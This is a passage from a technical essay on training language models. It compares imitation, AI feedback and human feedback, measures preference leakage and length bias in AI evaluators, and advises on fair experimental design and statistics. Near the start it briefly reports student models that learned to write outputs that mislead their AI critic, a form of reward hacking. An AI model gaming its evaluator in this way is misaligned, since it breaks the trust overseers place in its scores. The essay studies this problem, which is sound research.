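| Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | 86.0 |

The two 4B critics differed by less than a point, but their students differed greatly. Students trained with the distilled critics earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, whereas those trained with the other critics earned high scores only from those critics. The high scores don't show that the answers were good, because the students had learned to write outputs that mislead AI judges.

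All of these critics had learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores, but only the distilled ones had also learned from its reasoning. The earlier distinction between labels and text applies here to the critic rather than the student. Over as many as 1,200 training steps, a student can drift towards answers unlike any in its critic's training data. A critic that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b is probably more likely to score such answers as gpt-oss-120b would.

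Other results from Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. Students scored higher when their critics had copied long reasoning, about 980 tokens per answer, than when their critics had copied about 40 tokens. A list of criteria written by gpt-oss-120b raised the agreement of a non-reasoning 14B critic from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above that of the best reasoning critic. Its students still received high scores from the critic and low scores from gpt-oss-120b.

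This is distillation through the critic. A 4B critic learns to imitate gpt-oss-120b's preferences, and its feedback then trains the 8B student. The student is never shown gpt-oss-120b's text, and gpt-oss-120b doesn't judge the student's answers during training. A short description could accurately present the experiment as a 4B critic training an 8B student, but it would omit the stronger model. Readers can only find the confound if they know how the critic was trained as well as how large it is. The experiment compares critics with one another, so it doesn't show whether SFT on gpt-oss-120b's own answers would have worked as well.

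Distilled critics are becoming common. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains 1.7B-parameter critics on GPT-4o's verdicts about whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes ROPD, a method that compares a teacher's answers with the student's, turns the ways the teacher's answers are better into criteria, and rewards the student for meeting them. A stronger model can thus shape the reward even when its developer doesn't reveal its token probabilities.

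*Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the original student as the critic instead of a stronger model, on the grounds that models often judge answers better than they write them. Any improvement therefore can't come from a stronger model's judgments, though the student may still have learned much from earlier teachers.

The closest recent counterpart to the 2024 comparison on open-ended tasks is an experiment in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026). In the basic method, one model writes the prompts, answers them, grades the answers and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The researchers then gave one of these jobs at a time to a stronger model. Using it as the grader made little difference. Using it to write the answers for DPO made the student worse, but SFT on its highest-scoring answers produced a slightly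 better student than the basic method did.

Imitation again slightly outperformed preference training on open-ended tasks, even with a stronger critic available. The researchers suspect that a better grader added little because DPO used only the best and worst answers to each prompt, which the original model could already tell apart. They expect a better grader to matter more in reinforcement learning that uses every answer. The harm from DPO on the stronger model's answers resembles what Geng and colleagues saw when both answers in a pair came from models far better than the student. SFT on the best answers avoids that problem because it doesn't train the student against rejected answers.

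## Evidence on bias in the AI evaluator

GPT-4 was the teacher, the critic and the evaluator in the 2024 experiment, so the test could have favoured either imitation or feedback. Sharma and colleagues used the critic as the evaluator to reduce the risk of overoptimisation, in which a student scores better with its critic but worse by other standards. They expected this overlap to help feedback. They did not measure how much GPT-4 favours students that imitate it, a bias that would help imitation.

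### Measuring preference leakage

An AI evaluator may give inflated scores to students that learned from it or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then used SFT to train a version of Mistral 7B and a version of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from the pretrained base models so that no earlier teacher would interfere. The three teachers then served as evaluators and compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions).

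Take two models, 1 and 2, and the student that each one taught. Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate of model $i$'s student over the other student when model $j$ is the evaluator. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{11}-\bar w_1}{\bar w_1}+\frac{w_{22}-\bar w_2}{\bar w_2}\right),\qquad \bar w_i=\frac{w_{i1}+w_{i2}}{2}$$

Each fraction is how much a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two evaluators, divided by that average. For example, if each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher evaluates and 40% when the other model does, both averages are 50%. Both fractions are then 10/50, and the score is 20%.

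The real results were often about this large. On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral student taught by GPT-4o beat Gemini's student 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o was the evaluator, but only 36.8% of the time when Gemini was. The winner depends on the evaluator, and the score is 18.4%. When two students are evenly matched on average, the score equals the gap between the two evaluators' win rates in percentage points.

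The table gives scores averaged over the two tests, including later runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Pair of models | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

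A score near zero means that the two evaluators gave similar verdicts overall, but they could still share a bias. If GPT-4o and Llama both favoured the same style, they could overrate the same student and still score zero. A high score also doesn't show which evaluator is biased. Li and colleagues asked three people to compare the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Compared with their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least. A win rate from 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, so the order of the three evaluators is uncertain.

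The score also depends on how the researchers word the evaluator's instructions. For GPT-4o and Gemini, new wording raised the Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7% and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.4% to 16.5%. The bias is clearly present for this pair, but its exact size doesn't depend only on the two models.

### Why imitation passes on more of the bias

Li and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B students with DPO, after SFT on human-written answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each chose between two responses to every prompt, and a separate student trained on each model's choices. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% after SFT on the two models' own answers.

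A likely reason is that complete answers pass on a teacher's layout, tone and phrasing much more directly than labels do. But the two DPO students may also have been more alike, since both started from the same SFT on human text. That would leave the evaluators less to disagree about.

The bias is weaker when the evaluator is less closely related to the teacher. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average score was 8.9%. With evaluators from older series, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%. Part of this drop could come from the older evaluators' lower ability, because a less consistent evaluator shows all its preferences less clearly, including biased ones.

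The evaluators don't seem to recognise their students. When asked directly, they guessed at about chance level or worse. Yet a small text classifier could tell with 82.4% accuracy which of the three students had written an answer, so the answers did contain traces of their teachers.

To find out which traces matter, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. Removing the style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered it from 18.8% to about 14.5%. This is reasonable evidence that surface features account for some of the bias. However, having one model rewrite every answer also makes the answers more alike in other ways, which would lower the score whatever the cause of the bias.

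*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) offers the more general explanation that evaluators favor text they can easily predict. In the study, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models judged answers from all four families in 9,312 comparisons. No model judged its own answers, but each family still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own evaluator than from the other three. On average, the evaluators assigned tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other answers. Accounting for this difference removed 61% of the measured family effect. SFT trains a student to write text to which its teacher would assign a high probability, so the same tendency could explain why leakage is strongest after SFT.

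Real differences in quality can look like bias. Awuni and colleagues compared how different evaluators treated the same family. If they had instead compared each evaluator's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen would have seemed biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, largely because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. The leakage score similarly compares two evaluators on the same students.

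Correcting the bias afterwards is possible but difficult. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons that included answers from models related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. They define error bias as the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected it. The error bias was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 when they told GPT-4 to be impartial. It was 18.7 with paraphrasing, even though rewriting had helped in the other experiment. The best method, contextual calibration, reduced it to 7.3 by estimating the evaluator's bias from a separate set of similar comparisons and adjusting each verdict to account for it.

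### What leakage could mean for the GPT-4 experiment

Run C, in which students imitated GPT-4, matched or beat run B, in which they learned from GPT-4's choices. If leakage works in these runs as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments, it inflates C's scores more than the overlap between critic and evaluator inflates B's. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have had people or an unrelated model grade these students.

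A rough calculation shows that the effect could matter. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o's win rate for its own Mistral student was about nine points above the midpoint between the two evaluators after SFT. After DPO, the leakage score of 2.7% on that test implies a difference of a little over one point. If the midpoint is fair and GPT-4 had the same biases in the 2024 experiment, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a fair evaluator would have given Mistral 7B about 70% in both runs, instead of 77% in run C and 71% in run B, and imitation's lead would have disappeared.

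The near-tie is a coincidence, and the true correction could be much smaller or larger. Li and colleagues compared two students directly, while Sharma and colleagues compared each student with an older OpenAI model. Bias also varies between evaluators. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds that, after controlling for quality, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, older Claude models showed little of this bias, and Llama 3 8B disfavoured its own answers.

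The two studies also built their preference pairs differently. In the DPO runs of Li and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled responses, and both students in a comparison were trained on the same human-written SFT data. In run B, GPT-4 also supplied only labels, but one answer in each pair came from GPT-3.5, which had also taught the student. In run D, GPT-4 wrote both the SFT data and one answer in every pair, so DPO could pass on its style almost as directly as SFT does.

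For that reason, the comparison between C and D is probably safer than the one between C and B. Both C and D students learned from GPT-4's text, so leakage should raise their scores by similar amounts. D would also benefit from being judged by the same model that gave its feedback, yet feedback added little or nothing in D. The finding that GPT-4's feedback did little for students it had already taught is therefore more reliable than the finding that imitating GPT-4 was at least as good as learning from its choices.

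### Longer answers

AI evaluators also tend to prefer longer answers, regardless of what taught the student. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the AlpacaEval questions normally, as briefly as possible, or in as much detail as possible. Against its normal answers, the brief answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

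They correct for this with a regression on the evaluator's verdicts. In simplified form, the probability that a model's answer to prompt $x$ beats the reference answer is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\big(\Delta/s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength compared with the reference, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so extra length has less and less effect. After fitting the weights $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$, the researchers set $\Delta$ to zero and average the resulting probabilities to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

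The correction matters for preference training because that training often makes answers longer. The win rate of one Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% after the correction. The win rate of a version of GPT-4 with answers about half as long rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

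Sharma and colleagues used the original AlpacaEval, which has no length correction. If DPO made their students' answers longer than SFT did, length bias would favour the feedback runs and offset some of the leakage in favour of imitation. The size of this offset depends on the length of GPT-4's answers, since the students in run C learned their answer length from them.

People also prefer longer answers, up to a point, so removing the effect of length can go too far. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares AI and human verdicts on several styles of GPT-4 answer. People preferred the detailed answers to the reference 61.6% of the time, while the AI evaluator gave them a win rate of 65.8% before correction for length and 54.1% after. For brief answers, the human figure was 10.8%, and the AI figure was 16.0% before correction and 35.2% after. The correction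 seems useful for ranking many different models, but it can be a poor estimate of what people would choose when length itself makes an answer better or worse.

Preference training can exploit features other than length. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2025) compared reward models' scores with Chatbot Arena votes and found that the reward models overrated models trained on preferences. It measured the mismatch on a scale from 0 (agreement with people) to 1 (the largest possible error). With GPT-4o mini as the opponent, one reward model's mismatch was 0.16 for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 0.64 for a version that outside researchers had trained further on preferences. Emojis also appeared 2.4 times as often in the answers that reward model preferred as in those it rejected. *CHARM* found a similar pattern on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, even with length-controlled win rates. This bias would favour feedback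 over imitation, so it works against leakage.

### Checks with other evaluators

*Judging the Judges* (2026) gives direct evidence of how much a student gains when its evaluator is related to its critic. The researchers trained students with reinforcement learning on different critics' scores and used GPT-4o mini to grade the students' answers to medical questions. They then regraded the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company.

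| Critic during training | GPT-4o mini's score | GLM's score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |

The students with GPT critics lost 3.1 and 5.1 points, while the others lost between 0.7 and 2.0. Under GPT-4o mini, the first three critics look equally good, but under GLM, DeepSeek is clearly ahead. An overlap between critic and evaluator can thus raise a score by a few points, more than the one point allowed for run B in the rough calculation above.

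Such overlaps do not always change the result. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), GLM 5.2 helped shape the reward and also served as the evaluator, but two unrelated evaluators also rated the new method better, by similar margins. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) trained four image models for virtual clothes fitting on AI rewards, and all four still beat the SFT baseline when an evaluator from another family scored them. This supports AI feedback, although the task is very different from chat.

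Several studies also found little or no family bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from AI scores and found no significant preference for any of three model families. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), evaluators from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ranked 11 models in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a small study of students fine-tuned to give dental advice, is perhaps the most relevant. A Qwen evaluator and four others rated a Granite student above a Qwen student on faithfulness and relevance.

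These results make it unlikely that family bias regularly overturns large differences between models, but they are less reassuring about small differences. Two evaluators can rank 11 very different models almost identically and still disagree about two versions of the same student that are six points apart. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a sizeable bias, with evaluators ranking their own family's answers 1.27 places higher out of eight than other evaluators did.

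An unrelated evaluator can also be wrong. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a competition in which none of the evaluators used the same kind of model as the students. The evaluators ranked a GPT baseline last of three systems, while manual grading ranked it first. Human judgments are therefore the more useful check on whether preference training improves on SFT.

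In *TUR-DPO* (2026), people judged 200 answers per task against those of a strong language model. On helpful dialogue, the SFT student won 58.2% of the time, the DPO student 64.7% and the PPO student 67.9%. The order was the same on summaries. Preference training's advantage over SFT therefore isn't just a product of AI evaluation, although each win rate has a standard error of more than three points. The AI evaluator sometimes rewarded fluent claims with weak support, which people marked down.

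Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, tested what preference training adds after good demonstrations. Experts in Islamic ethics wrote or edited about 2,800 answers for SFT. They also made about 5,400 preference pairs from answers they had curated and model answers they had found unacceptable. In blind comparisons on 150 new prompts between the SFT student and the baseline, experts preferred the student in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Between the SFT-only student and one with added preference training, they preferred the one with preference training in 28.0% and the SFT-only student in 20.9%, but the difference was not significant.

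This resembles run D, except that human experts replace GPT-4. Good demonstrations produced most of the improvement, and preferences from the same source added little that the test could detect. Because the evaluators were people, preference leakage from an AI can't explain the pattern. But the study has no AI critic, so it supports only the general idea behind run D, not any particular claim about AI feedback.

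The ranking of SFT and DPO can also depend on the evaluator's criteria. *PolyAlign* (2026) trained students to match the variety of human responses, and AI evaluators generally rated the SFT students above the DPO student. A Llama evaluator rated a modified form of DPO close to SFT, but a Qwen evaluator rated it much lower.

Comparisons of AI and human feedback have no imitation arm to benefit from leakage, but an evaluator related to the AI critic may still favour the AI-feedback student. Lee and colleagues avoided this in their main results by having people compare the finished students, so AI evaluator bias can't explain why human and AI feedback tied on summaries and helpful dialogue. The risk is greater when researchers compare whole datasets. A bias as large as the one in the medical regrading could explain much of UltraFeedback's 7.4-point lead over HH-RLHF in instruction following.

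## How to design a fair comparison

A strong model can serve as the teacher, a response source, the critic or the evaluator in an experiment. A fair design uses it only in the roles whose effects the researchers want to measure. Researchers have to vary the SFT teacher to compare AI feedback with imitation, but keep it fixed to compare AI feedback with human feedback, so a single pair of runs can't provide both comparisons.

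| | AI feedback against imitation | AI feedback against human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | same in every arm | same in every arm |
| Starting model | same pretrained model | same model after SFT |
| SFT teacher | vary: one weak, one strong | fix |
| Response source | student writes both responses | identical pairs in every arm |
| Critic | fix: the same model as the strong teacher | vary: people, a strong model, a model no stronger than the student |
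| Evaluator | people, or an AI unrelated to the teachers and critic | people who labelled no training pairs, or an AI unrelated to the AI critic |
| Tuning | equal number of settings and checkpoints | equal number of settings and checkpoints |
| Cost | equal examples, then equal spending | equal examples, then equal spending |

Preference training is usually an extra stage, so it can expose the student to extra prompts. If the feedback arm trains on 40,000 more prompts than the SFT arm, it may perform better for that reason alone. The SFT arm should therefore also get a second stage, in which the student imitates its teacher's answers to the same extra prompts.

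To study the response source, researchers can hold the critic constant. *ActiveUltraFeedback* does this by training one base model on datasets that differ only in how response pairs are chosen.

A comparison that holds the critic constant should also hold its prompt constant. When Lee and colleagues changed only the labelling prompt, people preferred the student trained with the better prompt 59% of the time, a bigger gap than any they found between human and AI feedback on summaries or helpful dialogue. The order of the responses also matters, especially for small critics. When the researchers swapped the two responses, PaLM 2 XS still picked the one in the same position 56% of the time, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. They averaged the critic's verdicts over both orders, and any comparison of critics of different sizes should do the same.

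SFT data go out of date while critics improve. Sharma and colleagues recommend that dataset makers version their AI-written SFT data and refresh them when better models appear, so that the teacher doesn't become weaker than the critic without anyone noticing.

### Four runs instead of two

The simplest design that exposes the stronger-teacher confound crosses two teachers with the presence or absence of feedback. The win rates here are invented.

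| SFT teacher | More SFT | Strong model's feedback | Gain from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% | 70% | 15 |
| Strong | 75% | 76% | 1 |
| Gain from the better teacher | 20 | 6 | |

A laboratory that ran only the weak-teacher row would report that feedback adds 15 points, while one that ran only the strong-teacher row would report a gain of one point and might give up on feedback. Both results would be correct for the students tested. The strong model's labels add 15 points when the student still has a lot to learn from that model, but only one point once the student has imitated its answers.

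The columns show the effect of a better teacher, which adds 20 points for a student that gets no feedback and 6 for a student that does. Having the strong model write answers gives 75%, while having it judge them gives 70%, so writing answers is the better use of it here by 5 points.

Statisticians call the difference between the two gains from feedback, 1 − 15 = −14 points, the interaction. It measures how much the two uses of the strong model overlap. If it were zero, feedback would help equally whoever taught the student, and the confound would not affect the estimate of what feedback adds. Very little of the −14 arises because a win rate has less room to rise when it is already high. In terms of Bradley-Terry reward, which has no ceiling, the 15-point gain is a difference of 0.65 and the 1-point gain is a difference of 0.05, so the larger gain is still more than ten times the smaller.

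### Adding human feedback

None of those four runs involves people as critics. To compare human and AI feedback, researchers should take one student after SFT, have it write two responses to each prompt, and collect both human and AI labels on every pair. Four arms then start from the same student:

- preference training on the human labels
- preference training on the strong model's labels
- preference training on labels from a critic no stronger than the student
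- more SFT, on the strong model's own responses to the same prompts

Comparing the arm with human labels to the arm with strong-model labels measures the effect of the judge. If the strong model's labels do better, the arm with the weaker critic shows whether the strong model's strength was the reason. The imitation arm shows whether training on the strong model's outputs works better than using it as a judge. Without that arm, a study could find a tie between human and AI labels and miss that imitation beats both.

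Lee and colleagues used a copy of the starting student as the critic for helpful dialogue. The copy scored responses from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and people preferred the trained student to the starting one 66% of the time. No stronger model gave feedback, although one may have helped to train the starting student.

A fifth arm with randomly shuffled labels would be easy to add, and would show how much improvement comes from training on the pairs at all, regardless of who judges them. In Tao and Li's experiment with a very small critic, a student trained on labels that all contradicted the human ones kept much of the gain.

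The evaluators should see the responses in random order without knowing which student wrote which, and they should not come from the pool that labelled the training pairs. If human grading of the full test is too expensive, people can grade a random sample while an AI grades everything. That AI should come from a different model family than the teachers and critics, because a related evaluator can inflate the result through preference leakage.

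### How many prompts

Sharma and colleagues tested their students on 805 prompts, which gave each win rate a standard error near 1.6 points. If two such win rates are independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}\times 1.6$, or about 2.3 points. The gap must then be at least about 4.5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. In the invented example, the 15-point gain is well above that threshold and the one-point gain is well below it.

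Two students tested on the same prompts aren't independent, however, since both tend to do well on the easy ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the two scores prompt by prompt and computing the standard error of those differences. This gives

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two students' scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 2.3 to 1.6 points and the necessary gap from 4.5 to about 3.1. This is a realistic value for many tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired difference usually varies about as much as a single model's score, which is what a correlation of 0.5 would produce. Pairing costs nothing, but it requires the verdict on every prompt, so researchers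 should publish those along with the averages.

Having each student answer every prompt several times also reduces noise. In Wang's example, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models need to differ by 11 points to be distinguished from noise without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. The benefit is probably smaller for chat, because the evaluator adds its own noise.

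To plan a test in advance, researchers can use a version of Miller's sample-size formula,

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference they want an 80% chance of detecting and $V$ is the variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences. For win rates near 75% and a correlation of 0.5, $V$ is about 0.19. Detecting a five-point difference then takes about 600 prompts, three points about 1,650, and one point about 15,000.

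Few teams will write the 15,000 test prompts needed to detect a one-point gain from feedback, so it makes more sense to decide beforehand what gain would be worth having. With 805 paired prompts, an observed gain of one point has a 95% interval from about −2 to 4. If the extra training stage is worthwhile only for a gain of at least five points, the result is enough to reject it, because the whole interval is below five. If a gain of two points would be enough, the test was too small to decide, and the researchers shouldn't report that feedback adds nothing.

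### How many training runs

These standard errors leave out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing recipes using one run of each, then repeated one recipe, changing only the seeds. The variance between runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions.

The amount that scores vary between runs differs widely across studies. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), plain DPO's score on grade-school maths had a standard deviation of 2.27 points over five runs. One variant scored 4.1 points higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of variants tested. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.5 points for two preference methods on AlpacaEval 2, and *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference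 Optimization* (2026) reports only 0.3 to 0.5. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation in their own setup.

The table shows what a spread of 2.3 points would do to a test with 805 prompts.

| Design | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, run-to-run variation ignored | 4.5 |
| Paired, run-to-run variation ignored | 3.1 |
| Paired, one run per arm | 7.1 |
| Paired, five runs per arm | 4.2 |

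With a single run per arm, pairing and extra prompts hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from training. The last two figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the spread as known. If the spread were 0.4 points, the necessary gap would be 3.3, and one run per arm would be nearly enough.

Pairing works for training runs too. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) computes the gain from DPO over SFT separately within each of five seeds, so an SFT model that is strong by chance raises both scores and isn't counted as a gain from DPO. Researchers should report the average over seeds, not the best run.

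Five arms also make ten possible pairs, so the chance of at least one false positive is well above 5%. Naming the two or three comparisons that matter in advance avoids most of the problem. For the rest, the Python library *evalci* (2026) corrects the significance levels across every pair.

### Errors from the evaluators

Extra ratings of the same responses add less evidence than ratings of new ones. Lee and colleagues had three people rank the responses in each of about 2,000 sets, which produced some 18,000 ratings. Because the three people's opinions on the same responses overlap, the sample size is closer to 2,000. Miller gives a formula that corrects the standard error for such clusters. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one.

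AI evaluators can change their verdicts when rerun on the same responses. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites an experiment that reran four evaluators ten times and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly on close calls. The choice of evaluator usually matters more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI models rated the safety of responses. The choice of model contributed 44% of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. Using three evaluators and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by about half but cost nine times as much.

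Comparisons between students should suffer less from evaluator bias. An evaluator that is equally strict with both students lowers both scores but leaves the difference unchanged. The comparison is distorted when an evaluator scores one student more leniently than the other, and a panel only removes that distortion if its members have different biases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-model panel is worth about two independent votes because the models' errors are correlated. Three evaluators from different companies are probably a better choice than the nine cheapest.

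### Matching by cost

Using equal numbers of examples allows a clean comparison of the judges, but the result can be a poor guide to what a developer should buy, since human labels, AI labels and written responses have very different prices.

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling one pair of summaries at $0.67 for a person and $0.06 for GPT-4, at 2023 prices and with two GPT-4 calls to cover both orders. At the same prices, having GPT-4 read a post of about 400 tokens and write a 50-token summary would cost roughly $0.015. A budget of $1,000 would then pay for one of these:

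- about 1,500 human labels
- about 17,000 AI labels
- about 67,000 AI-written summaries

If every arm has the same budget, the imitation arm gets four times as many examples as the AI-label arm and 45 times as many as the human-label arm. But for long responses, labels can be cheaper than answers, as Raghavendra and colleagues found for maths. A study should therefore report the tokens and hours of human work each arm used, so that readers can apply current prices.

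The estimates leave out computing time and the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI critic. Reinforcement learning with fresh samples uses far more computing time than SFT. A laboratory with idle processors and no annotation budget will rank the arms differently from one with an annotation budget and no idle processors. I would run both comparisons, using equal counts to compare the judges and equal spending to decide which method to use in practice.

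### Combining a few human labels with many AI ones

A cost-matched comparison could also include a mixed arm, which uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of AI labels. Pooling the two sets leaves the AI labels' bias in place because they outnumber the human ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the bias and subtracts it.

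Their method, debiased DPO, needs AI labels on the human-labelled pairs as well. Let $\ell(z)$ be the DPO loss on a pair with label $z$, where $\hat z$ is the AI's label and $z$ the human one. With $N$ AI-labelled pairs and $n$ human-labelled pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI pairs}}\ell(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{human pairs}}w_i\big[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\big]$$

The left-hand sum is ordinary DPO on the AI labels. The right-hand sum estimates how much the loss changes when AI labels replace human ones. On average the two AI terms cancel, leaving the loss that human labels would have given. The weight $w_i$ corrects for differences in where the responses came from. It counts a human-labelled pair more heavily if the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs would have been more likely to produce it. If one model wrote all the pairs, every weight is 1.

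Where the AI and the person agree, the bracket is zero. Where they disagree, it equals $\beta[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]$, the student's current margin in favour of the response the person preferred. Subtracting it pushes the student to widen that margin. The correction therefore depends only on disagreements, and fewer human labels are needed when the AI critic is usually right. However, the term rewards a wider margin without limit, so a flexible student could overfit a small set of human labels.

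Xia and colleagues tested debiased DPO on summaries. With trusted labels for 20% of the data, it had a win rate of 74.6%, compared with 71.8% for ordinary DPO on the same mixture and 81.6% for DPO with trusted labels throughout. With trusted labels for only 5%, the win rate was 69.5% for debiased DPO and 67.1% for ordinary DPO.

These results are promising but are weak evidence about real people. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the "human" labels for summaries and also served as the evaluator. The researchers deliberately made the AI critic favour longer summaries, and real biases may be harder to correct. With an unrelated GPT evaluator, the gain was 2.2 points with 20% trusted labels and 0.4 points with 5%. The reported intervals also cover only one trained model per method, so variation between training runs could account for gains of this size.

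A similar correction works for evaluation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the evaluator's error rates into the estimate of a model's score. Suppose two students each truly beat the reference on 60% of prompts, and the evaluator recognises 90% of those wins. If it also counts 20% of one student's losses as wins and 40% of the other's, the measured win rates are 62% and 70%. Estimating the evaluator's error rates separately for each student, from a human-graded sample of each, would let the correction remove this false eight-point gap, whereas using the same error rates for both would not.

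### Which controls the main studies met

| Study | Arm imitating the AI critic's own responses | Human and AI labels on the same pairs | Critic no stronger than the student | Evaluator independent of the critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues (Zephyr) | No, only top-ranked responses from a mixed pool | No | No | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues (Google's trial) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, people |
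| Dubois and colleagues (AlpacaFarm) | No | Yes | No | Partly, people from the labelling pool |
| Ivison and colleagues (14 datasets) | No | Nearly, for one source of pairs | No | Partly |
| Geng and colleagues | No, but arms imitating other strong models | No | Yes, a size rule replaced the critic | Mostly, through checkable answers |
| Tao and Li | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, a reward model and GPT-4 |

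The table omits the experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 because they used an answer checker instead of a critic. No study in it has all four controls. Google's trial lacked only the imitation arm. At the GPT-4 prices above, summaries of all 123,000 posts for that arm would have cost less than $2,000.

### When the source of a gain matters

A developer choosing between finished models doesn't need the four-run design, because users see only the finished model. If two models cost the same to run and one does better in a fair test on the developer's own task, it doesn't matter whether the gain came from the labels or the teacher. The evaluator still has to be independent.

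The objection fails once the developer has to decide what to train next. In the invented example, someone who saw only the weak-teacher row would choose feedback and get 70%, even though imitating the same strong model would have given 75%. Someone who saw all four runs might also skip the feedback stage after strong teaching, since a one-point gain may not justify the extra training.

The source of the gain matters most to a developer whose model is already the strongest available. That developer has no stronger model to use, so it can't get the 20-point gain from a stronger teacher or a 15-point gain from a stronger critic. It needs evidence from the arms that use human labels or a critic no stronger than the student. Researchers who want to know whether people can supervise models more capable than themselves need those arms for the same reason, and they can learn very little from a win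 rate obtained with GPT-4's help.
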